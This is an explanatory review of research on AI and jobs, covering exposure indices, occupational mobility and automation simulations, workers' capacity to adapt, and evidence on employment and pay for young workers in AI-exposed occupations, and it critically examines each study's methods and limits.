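In *The Iceberg Index*, a study led from MIT, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) describe 151 million American workers by more than 32,000 skills and estimate which of these skills existing AI tools can perform. Skills within AI's reach account for 11.7% of wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year, mostly in administrative, financial and professional work. Those in computing and technology, where AI use is already visible, account for 2.2%.

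The 11.7% is a share of wages, so it doesn't mean AI can replace 11.7% of workers. The index would be 11.7% if AI could perform skills worth 11.7% of the pay in every occupation. No job would then be close to full automation, and the economy might lose no jobs. The index would also be 11.7% if AI could do everything in jobs that account for 11.7% of pay and nothing in any other job, but that economy could lose millions of jobs.

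The figure also depends on how the researchers divide wages among skills. A law firm pays a paralegal one salary and doesn't record how much of it is for writing. The figure is somewhat lower than the 15% of the wage bill that goes to tasks a language model alone could speed up, according to GPT-4's 2023 labels, but the two measures count different things.

### Exposure to robots

Most exposure scores give little information about whether a machine could do physical work. Sartor and colleagues built an index to measure this. They used 78 documents on robotics to list 16 capabilities, such as grasping objects, moving over rough ground and planning a route. They then had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, and combined the ratings using the same formula as the Felten index.

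The table compares the two indices for some of the 22 job families. Zero is the average for all occupations, and the unit is one standard deviation:

| Job family | AI exposure | Robotics exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 1.45 | −1.11 |
| Legal | 1.39 | −1.43 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Food preparation and serving | −0.77 | 0.22 |
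| Production | −0.80 | 0.98 |
| Transport and moving goods | −0.73 | 1.01 |
| Construction and extraction | −1.33 | 1.12 |

The two rankings are almost opposite, with a correlation of −0.93 across all 22 families. The computing scores are less certain than the others because changes in occupational codes left only about 200,000 computing workers in the comparison.

The formula helps produce this result. In the earlier example with two abilities, the office job scored 5 for AI and the manual job scored 2. Suppose the ratings for robots are 1 for written comprehension and 6 for stamina. The office job then scores (1 × 16 + 6 × 4) / 20 = 2, and the manual job scores (1 × 4 + 6 × 16) / 20 = 5. Both indices average over the same abilities, so a job that relies more on physical abilities tends to rise in the robot ranking and fall in the AI ranking.

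A job can be exposed to both technologies. Software can prepare a plumber's quotes and schedule appointments, and a robot might one day do some of the repairs. Healthcare practitioners are close to average on both indices, which could mean that each technology affects a different part of their work.

Robotics exposure falls as pay (rank correlation −0.42) and required education (−0.71) rise. It is also highest in occupations with few women. The idea that education protects a job fits the robotics scores much better than the language-model scores.

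Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound, because it leaves out cost, safety rules and what robots can do today. Hand sewers have the third-highest score of 774 occupations, although cloth is hard for a robot to sew because it bends and slips. The formula raises their score because the job requires a lot of dexterity, even though that makes it harder to automate. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff (2026) instead rated whether robots demonstrated so far can do each physical task on O*NET's list, which comes closer to measuring what robots can do now.

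AI systems did far worse on longer tasks in recent tests, according to figures Nordqvist cites from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. The leading system succeeded 89.4% of the time on a set of fairly short tasks that involved handling objects. In a 2025 contest with longer household tasks, the leading team completed only 12.4%. Both tests took place in computer simulations, and a real building site would present further problems.

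### Dull, dirty and dangerous jobs

People often justify automation as a way to free workers from dull, dirty and dangerous work. Yu (2026) examined whether the jobs most exposed to AI fit that description in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*. Yu sorted 21 of O*NET's ratings of working conditions for 754 occupations into three groups: dangerous (hazards and protective equipment), dirty (outdoor work and unpleasant surroundings) and dull (repetition, work at a machine's pace and a lack of freedom to make decisions). Yu then standardised the three groups' scores and averaged them with equal weight.

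More exposed occupations had lower scores in all three groups, whether Yu measured exposure with the 2023 ratings or the Felten index. Language models are therefore most relevant to jobs with relatively good conditions.

Much of this link exists because noise, weather and hazardous equipment are more common in physical jobs. When Yu allowed for physical demands, education, training and pay, the link became much weaker. With the 2023 ratings it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but with the Felten index it remained negative. Knowing that a job is unpleasant may therefore add little to an estimate of its exposure based on its physical demands and education.

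The dull group also combines different problems. With the 2023 ratings, exposure was more negatively linked to a lack of freedom than to repetition and machine pace, though Yu didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. A clerk who decides how to organise repetitive work could have the same dullness score as one who must follow a fixed procedure.

An exposure score also can't show whether AI would improve a worker's day. A tool that writes a factory worker's shift report saves time but doesn't reduce the noise or make a hazardous machine safer. O*NET's ratings don't record what workers want to change, either. Yu cites a study of assembly workers who wanted less rushing and fewer safety problems, but valued some of the physical and social parts of their work.

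## Where workers in exposed jobs can move

An exposure score describes a single occupation, but people who lose a job look for work in other occupations too. If software replaces many statistical technicians, they may find jobs in growing occupations that need similar skills. Machines can do little of the work in childcare, but childcare workers may have to compete for vacancies with people from shrinking occupations. This competition is an indirect form of exposure that ratings of childcare tasks can't measure. To estimate it, researchers need to know which jobs people can move between.

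### Comparing tasks

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured the distance between occupations from what people do at work. They used surveys in which German employees said which of 19 tasks they performed. For each of 64 occupations, this gave a list of 19 numbers, the shares of workers who do each task. Such a list can be drawn as an arrow in a space with 19 dimensions, and the distance depends on the angle between two arrows:

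distance = 1 − (sum of a × b) / (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

Here a and b are the shares of workers in the two occupations who do a task, and the sums run over all tasks. The distance is 0 if the occupations use tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common.

Take teachers and bakers, with only three tasks. The shares come from the German survey, except for the 5%, which is invented:

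| Task | Teachers | Bakers |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching or training others | 91% | 34% |
| Organising work and managing staff | 39% | 30% |
| Making or installing things | 5% | 88% |

The sum of a × b is 0.91 × 0.34 + 0.39 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.47. Both square roots are about 0.99, so the distance is 1 − 0.47 / (0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.52. Without the third task, the distance would be only 0.05, because bakers also train apprentices and organise work. The result depends heavily on which tasks the survey covers.

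The average distance between two occupations was 0.24. Printers and paper workers were closest, at 0.002, and bankers and unskilled construction workers were furthest apart. Gathmann and Schönberg compared these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 workers. Men who changed occupation moved to similar ones more often than they would have by chance, and as they gained experience, their new occupations were closer to their old ones. Displaced workers who found jobs in similar occupations lost an estimated 12% of their wages, while those who had to move to very distant ones lost almost three times as much. The histories cover West German men from 1975 to 2001, so the losses may differ today.

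The angle between two jobs depends on the proportions of the tasks they involve, not the amounts. It is also the same in both directions, even when moving one way is harder. A lawyer could do most of a paralegal's work without more training, but a paralegal needs years of study and a licence to practise law.

### Counting job moves

Actual job moves reflect licences and entry requirements that a list of tasks leaves out. In *Skill relatedness and firm diversification*, Neffke and Henning (2013) used job moves to measure how similar industries' skill requirements are, reasoning that people who change jobs tend to stay where their skills are valued. In *Skill-relatedness matrices for Germany*, Neffke, Otto and Weyh (2017) applied the idea to occupations as well, using about 25 million moves between 1975 and 2010.

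Large occupations attract many people from everywhere, so the researchers divided the observed number of moves by the number they would expect if workers chose at random:

R = observed moves / expected moves

Suppose 1,000 people leave occupation A, and 2% of everyone who changes occupation goes to B. Then 20 people should move from A to B by chance. If 60 do, R is 3. The researchers rescaled the ratio to run from −1 to 1:

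skill relatedness = (R − 1) / (R + 1)

An R of 3 gives 0.5, and an R of one-third gives −0.5. The measure can depend on the direction of the move, since many paralegals may become lawyers while few lawyers become paralegals.

Job moves have their own drawbacks as evidence. If workers don't move from one job to another, they may lack the skills, or the new job may pay less or have no openings. Neffke and colleagues also counted only direct moves between full-time jobs, leaving out people who had been out of work in between. That makes sense for measuring skills, but people who lose their jobs to automation may have to accept moves that people with a choice would avoid.

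### A simulated labour market

Distances show where workers could go, but not whether they would find a vacancy there. To study both, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, simulated a labour market of 464 occupations. The links between occupations are the probabilities of moving from one to another, calculated from the moves of American workers between 2010 and 2017. Each round of the simulation represents 6.75 weeks:

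1. Employers lay off a few workers and open a few vacancies at random, at the same rates in every occupation.
2. Where demand has fallen, employers lay off extra workers. Where it has risen, they open extra vacancies.
3. Each unemployed worker applies for one job. Workers are more likely to apply to an occupation if it has many vacancies and a strong link to their previous one.
4. Each vacancy with any applicants goes to one of them at random. The other vacancies stay open.

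Suppose an unemployed clerk has a link of 0.55 to clerical work, 0.30 to reception work and 0.15 to childcare, and these occupations have 10, 50 and 100 vacancies. Multiplying links by vacancies gives 5.5, 15 and 15. The clerk has a 15% chance (5.5 / 35.5) of applying for another clerical job, a 42% chance of applying for a reception job and a 42% chance of applying for a childcare job.

Because applicants don't coordinate, some vacancies get several applications and others get none. With s applications for v vacancies, the share of vacancies filled is about

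1 − e^(−s/v)

If 100 people apply for 100 childcare jobs, about 63 are hired. If 100 former clerks also apply, about 86 of the 200 are hired, so each applicant's chance falls from 63% to 43%. An unemployed childcare worker will therefore take longer to find a job, even though childcare itself has not changed.

The researchers then introduced automation gradually over 30 years, with most of the change happening in about ten of them. They treated Frey and Osborne's probability for each occupation as the share of its working hours that machines would take over. To keep the total number of jobs constant, they shortened everyone's hours. For example, suppose two occupations have 100 workers each, and the first loses 80% of its hours while the second loses 20%. Half of all the work remains, so halving everyone's hours keeps all 200 jobs, but the first occupation now has work for 40 people and the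 second for 160.

They ran the simulation with the observed links, and again with a labour market in which anyone could move anywhere equally easily:

| | Free movement | Observed links |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before automation | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Peak unemployment during automation | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Unemployed for over 27 weeks, before automation | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Unemployed for over 27 weeks, at the peak | About 1.0% | 2.6% |

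Limits on movement therefore raised unemployment by 29% even before automation began, and more than doubled the increase that automation caused.

Occupations with the same automation score also fared differently. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation probability of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 21% among dispatchers and fell by 17% among pharmacy aides, who could move more easily into growing occupations. These changes are relative to each occupation's own rate, so a 21% rise would take a rate of 2% to about 2.4%. In the 2019 version of the study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the effect of the links at roughly 25%, with a rise of about 19% for dispatchers and a fall of about 19% for pharmacy aides.

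Long-term unemployment also rose among childcare workers and electricians, whose automation probabilities are below 0.2, because workers from shrinking occupations competed for their jobs. The limits on movement were more likely to hurt low-paid occupations. Almost all high-paid occupations did better with the observed links than with free movement.

### Mismatch rather than lost work

The simulation measures the disruption caused when jobs disappear in some occupations and appear in others. It can't show what happens if the total amount of paid work falls, because in the simulation shorter hours make up for every job lost. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used suitability for machine learning instead of Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they divided the scores by 5 to get automation levels, so a typical score of 3.45 became 69%. The simulation thus removed about two-thirds of the work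 in most occupations, but total unemployment hardly changed because most occupations lost a similar share.

If that much work disappeared, employers probably wouldn't just shorten everyone's week without cutting jobs. In another test, the researchers let total demand for workers fall, and automation then displaced more people in every occupation.

The simulation also leaves out wages. If former clerks crowd into childcare, pay there may fall until employers want to hire more people. The simulation would then overstate unemployment but miss the loss of pay. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* adds that when displaced workers push down wages elsewhere, firms there have to reconsider which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Cheaper labour could slow automation in the jobs that displaced workers enter.

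By contrast, the simulation understates how hard it is to find a job nearby, because it lets workers take one anywhere in the country. It also keeps the links between jobs fixed for 30 years, although training courses, new licences or AI itself could create some links and remove others.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose the simulation's settings to reproduce how American unemployment and vacancies moved together from 2008 to 2018. Matching those totals does not test the results for particular occupations. The automation scores also predate language models and rate more low-paid jobs as at risk than current scores do. The comparison of dispatchers and pharmacy aides is therefore good evidence that links between occupations can matter a lot, but it does not reliably predict what will happen to either job.

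### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined a current exposure score with an index of how well workers could cope if they lost their jobs. The exposure score is the 2023 ratings with half credit for further software. The index covers 356 occupations with about 96% of American workers and has four parts:

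- Savings: the typical worker's wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles and after subtracting unsecured debt. Savings let people search for longer before they have to accept a job.
- Transferable skills: how similar the occupation's O*NET skills and work activities are to those of other occupations.
- Local density: how many jobs of all kinds there are per square mile where the occupation's workers live.
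- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score because older workers find it harder to get new jobs.

Manning and Aguirre standardised the four parts, averaged them with equal weight and converted the result to a percentile. A capacity of 14% means that workers in the occupation are, on average, better placed than 14% of American workers.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
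|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

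Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all the workers covered, are in the lowest quarter for capacity. Most of them do clerical and administrative work. Their share of employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But the share varies little across the country, and is between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of urban areas.

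Exposure and capacity have a correlation of 0.50, mainly because of money and location. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Highly exposed workers can afford to be out of work for longer than most people, but they have only a small advantage in moving to another occupation. Manning and Aguirre also note that studies have found little evidence that savings lead to better-paid new jobs.

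The index uses averages, so it doesn't reflect individual circumstances, such as a web developer's large debts or a secretary's well-paid spouse. Savings data for some occupations come from as few as 15 people. The main pattern remained when Manning and Aguirre changed the index's components and how they combined them, so the low scores of clerical workers don't depend on one particular choice.

### When related jobs are exposed together

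The skill part of the index has a weakness that matters more for AI than for the loss of a single employer. Its formula is

T = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

where the sums run over all the occupations a worker might move to, and growth is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projection. Suppose there are two such occupations with a million jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.9 and should shrink by 10%, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and should grow by 10%. T is then (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1) / (0.9 + 1.1) = 0.68, compared with 0.70 if neither changed. Projected declines of this size barely lower the score, and the formula ignores AI exposure except where the bureau has already allowed for it. A secretary's skills count as transferable to the work of general office clerks and receptionists, even though AI may reduce demand for all three.

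Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that unemployment lasted in the simulation because neighbouring occupations tended to have similar automation levels, which trapped workers in parts of the network with no good alternatives. When they shuffled the automation levels among occupations at random, the results supported this explanation. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, found that links through shared skills increased the burden of automation in some sectors and reduced it in others.

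Under the formula for filling vacancies, each of 200 applicants for 100 jobs has a 43% chance of being hired. If AI also halves the number of vacancies in the occupation they are applying to, about 49 of the 200 are hired, and each applicant's chance falls to 25%.

*AI and jobs* places newer exposure scores on a network that links occupations by their shared work activities, giving more weight to rare activities. Management, office work, and business and finance have the highest exposure and lie near the centre. This position could help their workers move, because many other occupations use the same skills. But large job losses there could also cut off routes that other workers use to change occupation. The resulting map can't show which effect would be larger, because it includes only broad groups and doesn't simulate job searches.

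Workers could leave the exposed part of the network, but the jobs least exposed to language models tend to be the furthest from office work. The longest move in the German data, for example, is between banking and unskilled construction, and long moves came with the largest pay losses. Skilled trades such as electrical work pay better but require training. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues simulated retraining by adding links between occupations with rising long-term unemployment and occupations with falling long-term unemployment that shared work activities with them. This softened the effects of automation, but each new link assumes that retraining works, so the result doesn't show how many people a real course would help.

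AI could also change the distances between jobs. Two jobs may be close today because both require a lot of writing. If language models do the writing, a worker who moves from one to the other brings fewer skills that the new employer will pay for. Manning and Aguirre warn that workers with highly transferable skills could lose this advantage if AI makes whole skills redundant across many occupations. But AI that simplifies difficult tasks could make some jobs easier to move into, which would increase competition for the people already in them.

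So far there is little sign that workers are leaving exposed jobs in large numbers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined how often young Americans in the most exposed fifth of jobs moved to less exposed occupations. It estimated an increase of 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 5.5%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. This is compatible with no change or with an increase of about two points, which would be large compared with the starting rate.

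## How well the scores predict employment and pay

Few workers seem to be leaving exposed jobs for less exposed ones, but employers may still be hiring fewer people into exposed jobs. Economists test this by comparing employment or pay in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI spread.

### The before-and-after test

The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in exposed occupations) − (change in less exposed occupations)

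If employment grows by 4% in exposed occupations and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect is −6 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. The difference measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

More and less exposed occupations might have diverged even without ChatGPT. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic and then lost ground. Remote work also spread in many of them, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners. Researchers can check whether the groups were already diverging before ChatGPT, and can compare occupations that these changes affected equally.

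AI can also affect the comparison group, so a relative decline in employment doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. Suppose the exposed group and the comparison group each start with 100 workers, and ten people who would have been clerks become childcare workers instead. Employment falls to 90 in the exposed group and rises to 110 in the comparison group. The estimated effect is −20 percentage points, although the total number of jobs is the same.

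### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known test is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings, with half credit for tasks that need further software.

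Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. This is no sign of widespread job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment of young workers in exposed jobs is lower by

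1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. If some young people took less exposed jobs because they couldn't find more exposed ones, the 19% figure overstates how many went without work.

An earlier figure of 16%, still widely quoted, comes from a different comparison. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of whole firms growing or shrinking. In the 2026 version, this comparison gives a decline of about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the next fifth. With stricter rules about which firms to include, the decline for the most exposed fifth is about 5% and no longer statistically significant.

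Brynjolfsson and colleagues had meanwhile improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, and they acknowledge that the within-firm results are sensitive to these changes. They now emphasise the simpler comparison, which doesn't account for differences between firms. It shows a gap that widened steadily from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as the rate for less exposed jobs, but firms hired fewer replacements.

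The decline also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand a task over or get help with it. In occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for handing tasks over, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was under 2 points for workers over 30. Higher scores for getting help were associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40 but had no clear link to young workers' employment.

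Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence of how AI affects employment. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what beginners offer, and complements knowledge gained through experience. The results fit this explanation. However, errors in matching chats to occupations carry over into the classification, and the jobs whose tasks people hand over to Claude may have had other problems.

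### Interest rates, the hiring boom, remote work and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed fifths while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms that have been in the data since 2018:

| Characteristics held constant | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
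|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

With all three held constant, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain.

According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit this timing better than ChatGPT's release does. Frank, who helped build the 2018 skill network, and four colleagues also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

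Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also find that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. This is a reasonable answer, but their measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms and other employers of office workers.

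The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the decline but not all of it. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall returned employment to its old relative level by about November 2022. If the end of the boom explained the whole decline, it should have stopped there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points.

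The dispute over remote work is harder to settle. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements to study the share of new hires that went to junior workers, and found that its link with AI exposure largely disappeared once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same equation to ADP's records and got the opposite result. Between 2019 and 2025, each additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with an extra fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of hires, or 1.5 points after allowing for remote work. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job. Nearly half of the 1.1-point drop had happened by 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused much of that part.

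Holding education constant cuts the gap roughly in half, more than any other adjustment. Education is also the hardest explanation to separate from AI, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If graduates have had trouble finding work for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. Exposed jobs with few graduates also lost young workers while similar but less exposed jobs gained them, so a weak market for graduates can't be the whole explanation.

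The difference between young and experienced workers helps rule out changes that would affect a whole occupation, but causes other than AI could also produce it. Hiring and separations have both slowed across the American economy, which hurts people who need a first job more than people who already have one. Many exposed jobs recruit graduates in their early twenties, so this effect would be strong in those jobs at ages 22 to 25. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree.

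*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) leaves open whether AI is the cause: "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." The evidence makes it unlikely that interest rates or the pandemic alone explain the 19%, but it doesn't show how much of it is due to AI.

### Results from national surveys

ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. The firms in the study are larger than average, have all survived since 2021 and employ more people in exposed occupations. If young workers have moved to start-ups or other firms outside the sample, the data would show a fall in their employment even though they still have jobs.

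Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 13.2 points less than in the least exposed fifth in ADP's records, but by only 2.2 points less in the survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero.

The two sources agree well about some industries and conflict about others:

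| Industries | Gap in ADP's records | Gap in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, mainly to improve its estimates of immigration, and warns against comparing totals across years. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is 4.7 points, still much smaller than the gap in ADP's records. The decline for young office workers in business and finance therefore looks real, but the 19% shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

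Some of the studies that seem to contradict these results examine employment in exposed jobs overall, rather than among young workers. Several groups, including Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, found no widespread decline in these jobs. ADP's records also show no such decline for workers of all ages combined. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change for them barely affects the total.

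*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is a more direct challenge because it covers a group that should be vulnerable. In the Current Population Survey, unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 was no higher than in earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one, whom the standard measure leaves out, raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

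Both results could be correct. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a hospital office counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but is absent from the count of young programmers in ADP's. The survey also has fewer young workers than ADP's data, so it could miss a small increase in joblessness. But if AI had left a large share of recent graduates without any job, the increase should have appeared in the survey.

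Other studies support the payroll results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Quarterly US government data by age and industry show a similar pattern.

### Other exposure scores

Using a different exposure score hardly changes the main result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with five other scores: suitability for machine learning, the Felten index, two versions of that index for language models and image generators, and Microsoft's AI applicability. In each case, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed fifths.

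This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because suitability for machine learning barely predicts which occupations use AI but gives much the same result as scores that predict use far better. The scores may all be picking out occupations that had trouble for some shared reason, which may or may not be AI.

In the states where people use Claude most, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states where people use it least. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but it is only weak evidence of one. States with heavy AI use also differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms, and the researchers couldn't identify which firms in ADP's data had adopted AI.

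The choice of score matters more in other studies. Yin and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect on local labour markets changed sign when a different language model rated the tasks. The result for young workers may be more stable because it depends only on sorting occupations into broad groups, which most scores do similarly.

The evidence on pay is less consistent than the evidence on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, for either young or older workers. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and tips, so the study could have missed changes in those.

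By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, found an effect on pay but none on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure with records of Claude use. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners.

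An estimated 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the 6.7% figure probably means that pay is that much lower, not that it grows slightly more slowly. The affected workers are only about 4% of the workforce, and the figure for service workers may come from very few occupations. Few people in those jobs use AI, so some other change in the occupations seems more likely to have cut pay by a quarter.

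### Why a good score can fail to predict jobs

A score that ranks exposure perfectly might still not predict employment, because employment also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI raises the output of every worker in two equally exposed occupations by 25%. If wages are the only cost and firms pass on the savings, prices fall by 20%. In the first occupation, customers respond by buying 50% more, so employment grows by 20% (1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2). In the second, they buy only 10% more, so employment falls by 12% (1.1 / 1.25 = 0.88).

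Exposure scores can also fail to predict employment and pay because of differences in adoption. Receptionists, for example, use AI far less than exposure ratings predict, so finding no job losses among them would show little about what happens when AI does their work. Even where workers use AI, tasks that it can't speed up may limit the effect on output.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. But a growing firm may adopt AI because it can't hire fast enough, and a struggling one may adopt it to cut costs. Firms may also stop hiring in expectation of AI that they don't yet have. Hampole and colleagues use universities' supply of AI graduates to deal with the first of these two problems.

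Official projections can't replace these tests because they are forecasts. The Upjohn Institute reports that employment is projected to grow between 2024 and 2034 in all four of Horrigan and Vasilauskas's exposure quartiles, and that jobs in the most exposed quartile that require a degree account for nearly 40% of all projected growth.

### Changing requirements within jobs

AI could also change what a job requires without changing how many people do it. In the IZA working paper *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) looked for such changes in O*NET between 2011 and 2025. They multiplied the level of each skill, ability and knowledge area by its importance, then calculated how much the result changed in each occupation.

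The researchers measured AI exposure in two ways. One uses language models' results on 383 benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, and matches the benchmarks to O*NET's requirements by how similar their descriptions are. The other counts publications about AI that contain words related to each requirement. The most exposed requirement is deductive reasoning on the benchmark measure and stamina on the publication measure. The researchers attribute the stamina result to interest in robots, but it may also show that counting words is unreliable.

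Within an occupation, more exposed requirements increased relative to less exposed ones. An exposure 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a change about 0.5 percentage points higher on the benchmark measure and 0.4 points higher on the publication measure. But when Cantarella and colleagues added up all of an occupation's requirements, the total had fallen more in more exposed occupations. Across 372 occupations, the same difference in exposure was associated with a fall of 3.5 points on the benchmark measure and 6.5 points on the publication measure.

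Their explanation is that AI makes jobs more specialised, with higher proficiency in a narrower range of skills. The figures don't establish this. Suppose a clerk's score falls by 2 points for writing and by 6 for stamina. Writing, the more exposed requirement, has risen relative to stamina, but the job now requires less of both. The data would show the same two results, although the clerk hasn't become more proficient at anything. This scenario is realistic because most requirements fell over the period.

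The word "proficiency" is also doubtful, because the score multiplies a requirement's level by its importance. A requirement with a level of 50 and an importance of 60, both out of 100, scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If its importance rises to 70, the score rises to 0.35, even though workers don't need to be any better at it. When Cantarella and colleagues used levels alone, the link with exposure shrank by more than half on the benchmark measure and disappeared on the publication measure. So most of the relative increase seems to be in how much a skill matters, rather than in how good workers must be at it.

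Timing is a more serious problem. If an occupation had no rating for 2025, the researchers used the latest available one, and if it had none for 2011, they used the earliest. They left out only occupations last updated before 2013. An occupation last rated in 2015 could therefore count as evidence of change up to 2025. Most of O*NET's descriptions in 2025 still dated from before chatbots were common, and language models can't have caused changes recorded before the models were in use.

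Some of the changes may come from the re-surveying itself. New raters can judge the same job differently, and Cantarella and colleagues averaged the ratings within each year partly because some updates gave erratic scores. Random differences would mostly make a real pattern harder to see, but a systematic change in who answers could create a false one. For example, O*NET's growing use of experts affects its knowledge ratings, which have the strongest link with exposure on the benchmark measure.

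The published results can't show how much of the change is due to re-surveying. Comparing occupations rated since 2023 with those last rated earlier would help. If the pattern were just as strong in the older ratings, language models could not be the explanation.
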